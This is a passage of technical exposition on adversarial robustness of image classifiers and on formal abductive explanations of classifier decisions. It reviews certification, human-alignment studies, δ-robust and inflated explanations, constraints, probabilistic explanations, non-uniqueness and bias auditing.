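A year later, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used such images against a certified network. For 87 percent of handwritten test digits, a verifier had proved that the network gives the right answer and keeps it under any l_∞ change of up to 0.4. This bound is very large, since a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between them.

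A program made the altered images by finding the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moving the original towards it by up to ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70 percent of the people who classified it agreed on a new digit.

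| Altered images at ε = 0.4 | People agreed on a new digit | Certified network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 made by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 made by hand | 88% | 12% |

The two percentages in each row add up to 100, as one would expect if the network almost never gave the new digit that people saw. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96 percent of the time. The proof behind the 87 percent is correct, but verified robust accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack only if the true class is the same throughout the ball, and here it isn't.

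On the program's successful images at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a network with adversarial training at ε = 0.3. These percentages are based on only about 37 images. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with different values of ε and found that agreement with people fell as ε increased. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary one.

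Such a network can still score well on a test set. Tramèr and colleagues explain why with an artificial task, simplified here. The true class is the sign of x1, which is always 0.5 or −0.5 in the data. A second feature, x2, is always 1 or −1. It has no bearing on the true class but has the same sign as x1 in 95 percent of the data. Under l_∞ with ε = 0.6, a classifier that uses x1 is always right but never robust, since an attacker can reverse the sign of x1. One that uses only x2 is robust at every input in the data and has a verified robust accuracy of 95 percent. A developer who chose between them by verified robust accuracy would pick the second, even though it ignores the feature that determines the true class. The developer could see this from its abductive explanation, {x2}.

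Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels in a handwritten digit is a feature like x2, because it predicts the digit 8 fairly well in the standard dataset but would not do so in general. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, though networks trained with a large ε still did worse than an ordinary network.

This problem is hard to fix by choosing a better distance measure. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always places inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes is as hard to find as a solution to the classification task itself. With such a measure and one labelled example per class, a program could classify any input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

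### Is 8/255 already too large?

Most robustness research on CIFAR-10 uses an l_∞ distance of 8/255, far below 0.4. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested whether people's answers stay the same within that distance. The researchers trained a network that kept 73.71 percent accuracy under a standard set of attacks, a record at the time. Three of them and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The three researchers' accuracy was on average 25 percent lower on these images than on the unattacked originals.

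They judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four people had recognised the original class. In 39 percent of these, or about 284, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. So for nearly 3 percent of the 10,000 test images, the ball contains an image that most of these people put in another class. A network that was robust throughout that ball would disagree with them about that image. The four people were a tiny sample from the research team. But the altered images came from attacks on a single network, and a search for images that people misclassify might find more.

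Two later studies are weaker evidence. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) showed a lecture audience two images altered by at most 8/255, along with a short list of classes. Like the network, most people saw a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people can usually tell when someone has altered an image by 8/255, but they may notice the change without seeing a different object.

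The problem is less likely at the smaller distances common in certification. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple took an l_2 change of 19, more than 100 times the 36/255 at which LipNeXt and similar networks are certified. The right ε still varies between inputs, because some images are closer than others to an image of a different class.

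### Robustness as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues accept that l_p balls capture similarity only crudely, but defend robustness within them as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. If a change that nobody can see alters the prediction, the model has failed. They also argue that no one can write down a general definition of similar meaning that a verifier could use. A second network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker could fool both networks at once.

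Mangal and colleagues also describe l_p robustness as the "bedrock" for other kinds. The method for certifying rotations supports this, since it uses the same tools on a different set of inputs. The evidence that robustness itself carries over to other kinds of change is less consistent. Mangal and colleagues cite studies from 2019 and 2020 in which improving l_p robustness also improved robustness to other changes, and others that link it to better performance on unfamiliar data. The results of Moayeri and colleagues on backgrounds and household objects suggest the opposite.

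Robust networks do seem to represent images in a way people understand better. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that differ as much as possible from an original while keeping the response of a chosen unit in the network the same. Images from l_∞-robust networks were easier to interpret on average than those from an ordinary network. This doesn't contradict the digit experiments, which concerned the final class and changes within a fixed distance. However, other networks judged the images in the l_∞ comparison, and the images were harder for ordinary networks to interpret than for robust ones.

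The minimum requirement also has exceptions. In the earlier example, the lender's policy is to approve applicants with incomes of at least 30,000. A model that followed this policy exactly would not be robust for applicants just above the threshold, because their adversarial examples would be applicants just below it, whom the model is right to refuse.

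## What does a formal explanation fail to guarantee?

An abductive explanation holds whatever values the free features take, but only while the fixed features keep their exact values. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous manuscript, gives the example of a diagnosis explained by a blood pressure of 140.0 mmHg. The explanation might not hold for a reading of 140.1, even though the difference could be a measurement error.

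### Explanations that allow a range of values

One repair is the inflated explanation, as in the earlier example of the student's marks. It gives each feature i in an abductive explanation X a set E_i of allowed values, which includes v_i. The condition is

∀x in the input space: (x_i is in E_i for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

and no E_i can grow any further without breaking it. The sets need not be intervals. Izza and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and the colour of the car. For a young adult with a red car, the only abductive explanation fixes both features, so it covers one of the 18 possible combinations. The inflated version allows young adults and seniors, and red, blue, green and black cars. That covers eight combinations, which are all the ones this classifier considers risky.

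For numerical features, their program widens an interval in small steps and runs a solver after each one. Small steps require many solver queries, but a large step can overshoot the limit and leave the interval narrower than it could be. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* instead uses the solver to find the nearest value at which the class can change, and ends the interval just short of it.

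Izza and colleagues tested their method on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Across 38 datasets, it took an average of 7.11 seconds per input. They describe the extra running time as modest, which is true for most of the datasets but not all. On a census dataset, the average time rose from 0.19 seconds for the plain explanation to 0.40 for the inflated one, but on a breast cancer dataset it rose from 0.80 to 144.48. On three datasets the method could not widen anything, because every feature was yes-or-no, and allowing both values of such a feature would remove the constraint on it entirely.

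### Explanations that hold for a neighbourhood

Widening one interval can leave another with no room to move, so the anonymous manuscript chooses the width first. A set of features X is a δ-robust abductive explanation of v when

∀x in the input space: (|x_i − v_i| ≤ δ for every feature i in X) → κ(x) = κ(v)

and no smaller subset of X meets the condition. Each feature can also have its own δ. The name is easy to confuse with that of distance-restricted explanations, which some papers call "robust" too, but those limit the other group of features:

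| Explanation | Features in X | Features outside X |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | exact values | any value |
| Distance-restricted, under l_∞ | exact values | within ε |
| Inflated | as wide a range as possible | any value |
| δ-robust | within δ | any value |

If X contains every feature, the condition for a δ-robust explanation is the robustness formula under l_∞ with ε = δ. If a smaller set meets the condition, the full set does too. So an input has a δ-robust explanation exactly when the classifier is robust there for ε = δ. In the three-feature classifier, the input (1, 0, 0) has adversarial examples at every ε, so it has no δ-robust explanation for any δ above 0, even though x1 alone is a plain explanation.

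Every δ-robust explanation is a weak abductive explanation, but it may not be minimal, so the manuscript is wrong to state that every one is an abductive explanation. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), any two features are a plain explanation. With δ = 0.1, two features in X can fall to 0.4 each and the third to 0, for a total of 0.8, so a 0.1-robust explanation has to include all three. That set is not minimal as a plain explanation, because any two of its features are enough.

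The manuscript compares the two repairs on small neural networks for five datasets, with features scaled to between 0 and 1. A δ-robust explanation took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on average, while an inflated one took 4.6 to 34.9 seconds. The δ-robust explanations covered up to 20 to 50 percent of the "area" of the inflated ones, depending on the dataset. "Area" here probably means the sum of the interval widths, not a volume. In an example about the chemical composition of glass, the inflated explanation has zero volume because it fixes potassium at a single value, yet the manuscript reports that the δ-robust explanation covers 43 percent of it.

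The values of δ were small. On a dataset of leaf measurements, fewer than half of the inputs had a δ-robust explanation at δ = 0.03, so the network was robust at fewer than half of them for ε = 0.03.

The manuscript extends the method to groups of inputs in the same class, such as patients with similar records. The program averages the group, sets the allowed range of each feature to δ times its standard deviation within the group, and explains the average. The time this takes does not grow with the size of the group. To evaluate this, the manuscript ranks features by how often they appear in the explanations of the individual inputs, giving more weight to short explanations. The group explanations correlated with this ranking at 0.64 to 0.91, compared with 0.36 to 0.63 for SHAP.

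In the experiments, the guarantee did not cover all the members of any group. The largest δ was 0.18, and if a feature is normally distributed, only about 14 percent of inputs are within 0.18 standard deviations of the average. A group explanation is therefore proven for a hypothetical average patient, but is only a statistical summary of the real patients in the group.

### Robust predictions with unstable explanations

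A small change to an input can change its explanation without changing its class. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), every pair of features is an abductive explanation. At (0.49, 0.5, 0.5), {x2, x3} is the only abductive explanation, because x1 and either other feature add up to only 0.99. The classifier is robust at both inputs for ε = 0.1 under l_∞.

Two nearly identical inputs can even have explanations with no feature in common:

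| Input | Sum | Only abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99, 0) | 1.99 | {x1} |
| (0.99, 1, 0) | 1.99 | {x2} |

The inputs are 0.01 apart under l_∞, and the classifier is robust at both for ε = 0.49. If they were two loan applicants, one would learn that only the first feature mattered, and the other would learn that only the second mattered.

This happens because a plain explanation depends on inputs far from v. Whether x1 alone is enough at (1, 0.99, 0) depends on the class of (1, 0, 0), which is exactly on the threshold. Lowering x1 by 0.01 moves that distant input into class 0, while everything near the original input stays in class 1. A larger robustness radius does not prevent this.

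A δ-robust explanation solves part of the problem, because it is a weak plain explanation for every input within δ of v under l_∞. At (1, 0.99, 0) with δ = 0.01, the only δ-robust explanation is {x1, x2}, which is enough for both inputs in the table. But δ-robust explanations can also change abruptly. With δ = 0.1, any pair of features is a δ-robust explanation at (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), but only {x2, x3} is one at (0.59, 0.6, 0.6).

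### Inputs that cannot occur

A plain explanation has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. If a classifier's decision depends on a patient taking drug A and not drug B, an explanation that mentions both is longer than necessary, because taking A already rules out B. They fix this by checking only the inputs that satisfy the known constraints.

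Suppose that x3 is always at least as large as x2 in the three-feature classifier. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), fixing x2 keeps x3 at 0.5 or more, so the sum is at least 1 whatever x1 is. The explanations are therefore {x2} and {x1, x3} instead of the three pairs. The contrastive explanations also change, because freeing x1 and x3 could change the class only by setting x3 below x2, which is no longer possible.

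Taking constraints into account never makes the shortest explanation longer. A set of features that forces the class for all inputs also forces it for those that satisfy the constraints, though some of the features may no longer be needed. But the number of explanations can rise. For one finished game of noughts and crosses, Gorji and Rubin found eight explanations of a classifier's output without constraints. They found 11 when they added the rule that no square can hold both symbols, and 46 when they instead used the rule that players take turns, which implies the first rule.

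Cooper and Amgoud show that some of the additional explanations are redundant or misleading. Suppose a classifier assigns class 1 to anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, and only women can be pregnant. A pregnant woman's classification then has two explanations, that she is a woman and that she is pregnant. The second is redundant because the first covers everyone it covers.

In a more serious case, a classifier looks only at x1, but every possible input with x2 = 0 also has x1 = 0. At (0, 0), fixing x2 guarantees the class, so {x2} is an explanation even though the classifier never uses x2. There can be many such explanations. In another of their examples, the classifier returns the value of the last feature. With 20 features, the constraint is that the last feature is 1 exactly when at least 10 of the other 19 are 1. When all 20 features are 1, there are 92,378 explanations that omit the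 only feature the classifier uses.

Cooper and Amgoud's solution is to discard any explanation whose coverage lies strictly inside that of another. In the example with two features, {x1} covers (0, 0) and (0, 1), while {x2} covers only (0, 0), so {x1} remains. In the example with 20 features, only the last feature remains. This takes a lot of computation because the program has to compare each candidate with every other possible explanation, which is a harder kind of problem than an ordinary solver query. They also consider checking only a sample of inputs, such as a dataset. This takes much less computation, but an input outside the sample can match the explanation and get a different class.

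Somebody also has to supply the constraints. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, extract them from a dataset with a program that learns rules. This gives shorter abductive explanations and more accurate contrastive ones. A rule that holds throughout a dataset may still fail for a later input. In the earlier example, if an input such as (0, 0.5, 0) does occur, it matches the explanation {x2} but is in class 0. Yu and colleagues therefore report which rules each explanation relies on, so that people can check any rule they doubt.

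### Shorter explanations that hold with a stated probability

Even with constraints, an explanation can be too long to be useful. For a dataset of sonar signals, the plain explanations that Izza and colleagues computed fixed an average of 35.9 of 60 features. Probabilistic explanations reduce the number by allowing exceptions. A set of features X qualifies for a threshold θ when

P(κ(x) = κ(v), given that x_i = v_i for every feature i in X) ≥ θ

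where x is a random input. Marques-Silva uses a uniform distribution with independent features. With θ = 1 and features that take discrete values, the condition is the same as for a plain explanation.

To see how much shorter the explanations can be, take a classifier that adds up 784 pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and assigns class 1 if the total is at least 392. For an image in which every pixel is 0.6, the number of pixels in the explanation depends on θ as follows:

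| Guarantee | Fixed pixels |
|---|---|
| Every input | 654 |
| 99 percent of inputs | about 167 |
| 95 percent of inputs | about 123 |

The guarantee is also much weaker. With 123 pixels fixed, an attacker can still change the class by setting all the others to 0, which lowers the total to 73.8. The 95 percent figure also assumes that the free pixels are uniformly distributed. If they are mostly black in real images and average 0.13, the typical total is about 160, so nearly all such images are in class 0.

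Anchors, the sampling-based tool, has the same weakness. Most of its explanations for handwritten digits failed on at least one of the new backgrounds that Wu and colleagues tried.

A probabilistic explanation can also be short just because a class is common. In the three-feature classifier, five sixths of all inputs are in class 1, so at θ = 0.8 the empty set is an explanation for every input in class 1, including those on the threshold.

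Fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (0.1, 0.9, 0.5), fixing x1 lowers the probability of class 1 from 83.3 to 59.5 percent, because 0.1 is an unfavourable value. The deletion algorithm relies on this never happening, so a set from which no single feature can be removed may still contain a smaller set that qualifies. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider exact computation impractical for most models, because a program has to search through sets of features and measure the share of inputs in each class. For decision trees, a relaxed definition makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, but they call the resulting guarantees weak.

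### One explanation among many

None of these repairs makes explanations unique. Suppose a lender's model approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a high income, large savings, and a value of 1 for a protected attribute such as sex. An applicant who meets all three has three abductive explanations, one for each pair. The deletion algorithm returns a different pair depending on which feature it frees first:

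| First feature freed | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Protected attribute | income and savings |
| Income | savings and protected attribute |
| Savings | income and protected attribute |

All three are correct, but a lender that always frees the protected attribute first can give this applicant an explanation that omits it. So a single explanation without a protected attribute is no evidence that the model doesn't use it.

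An explanation that does include the protected attribute is evidence of bias, provided that every combination of values is possible. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) shows that the reasons for an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. Here the decision is unbiased, because changing only the protected attribute leaves the applicant approved. But the explanation consists of income and the attribute, and income alone would not guarantee approval, so the result must depend on the attribute for some applicants with a high income. In this model, those are the ones with small savings.

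To rule out such bias, an auditor has to check whether the attribute appears in any explanation. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that this check takes polynomial time for decision trees but is much harder for some other classifiers. Listing every explanation can also be slow. In the experiments on groups, computing all the explanations of one input with ten features took 183 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1,384 seconds.

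*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest possible explanation, but the lender's three pairs are all the same size. A smaller explanation can also cover fewer cases. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to predict the outcome of head injuries, with age divided into seven groups. For one patient, an explanation with three conditions applies to only one age group, while another with four conditions applies to five. Gorji and Rubin return both, since choosing between them requires a preference that can't be derived from the logic.

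Another approach is to summarise all the explanations. *ExplAIner* (2026), a language for querying classifiers, can express whether a feature is necessary, that is, whether it belongs to every explanation. In one of its examples, an input has the explanations {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, so x1 is necessary. The lender's applicant has no necessary feature.

Biradar (2024), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, combines the explanations into a score for each feature, arguing that one explanation may give too little information and all of them too much. But the scores don't preserve the guarantee that a particular set of features forces the class. Any method that treats features alike gives all three features equal scores both at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where two are enough to force the class, and at (0.45, 0.45, 0.45), where all three are needed. A reader who knows only that the scores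 are equal cannot tell how many features are needed.

### The model and the world

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls formal explanations "model-precise", meaning that they reflect the function the model computes, but that function can give wrong answers. Gorji and Rubin's decision tree was wrong for about a quarter of the patients in its test set, and each wrong prediction has correct explanations. Izza and colleagues explained a random forest that predicts whether people will reoffend. Their explanations fixed an average of 7.9 of 15 features, which was enough to guarantee the forest's answer, but the forest was right in only 61 percent of test cases.

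A formal explanation also does not identify causes. If a model predicts a high risk of heart disease and {blood pressure} is a contrastive explanation, some other blood pressure reading would change the prediction. The explanation does not show whether lowering the patient's blood pressure would prevent the disease, which is a medical question. The proof would be just as valid if the model had learned a coincidence in its training data.
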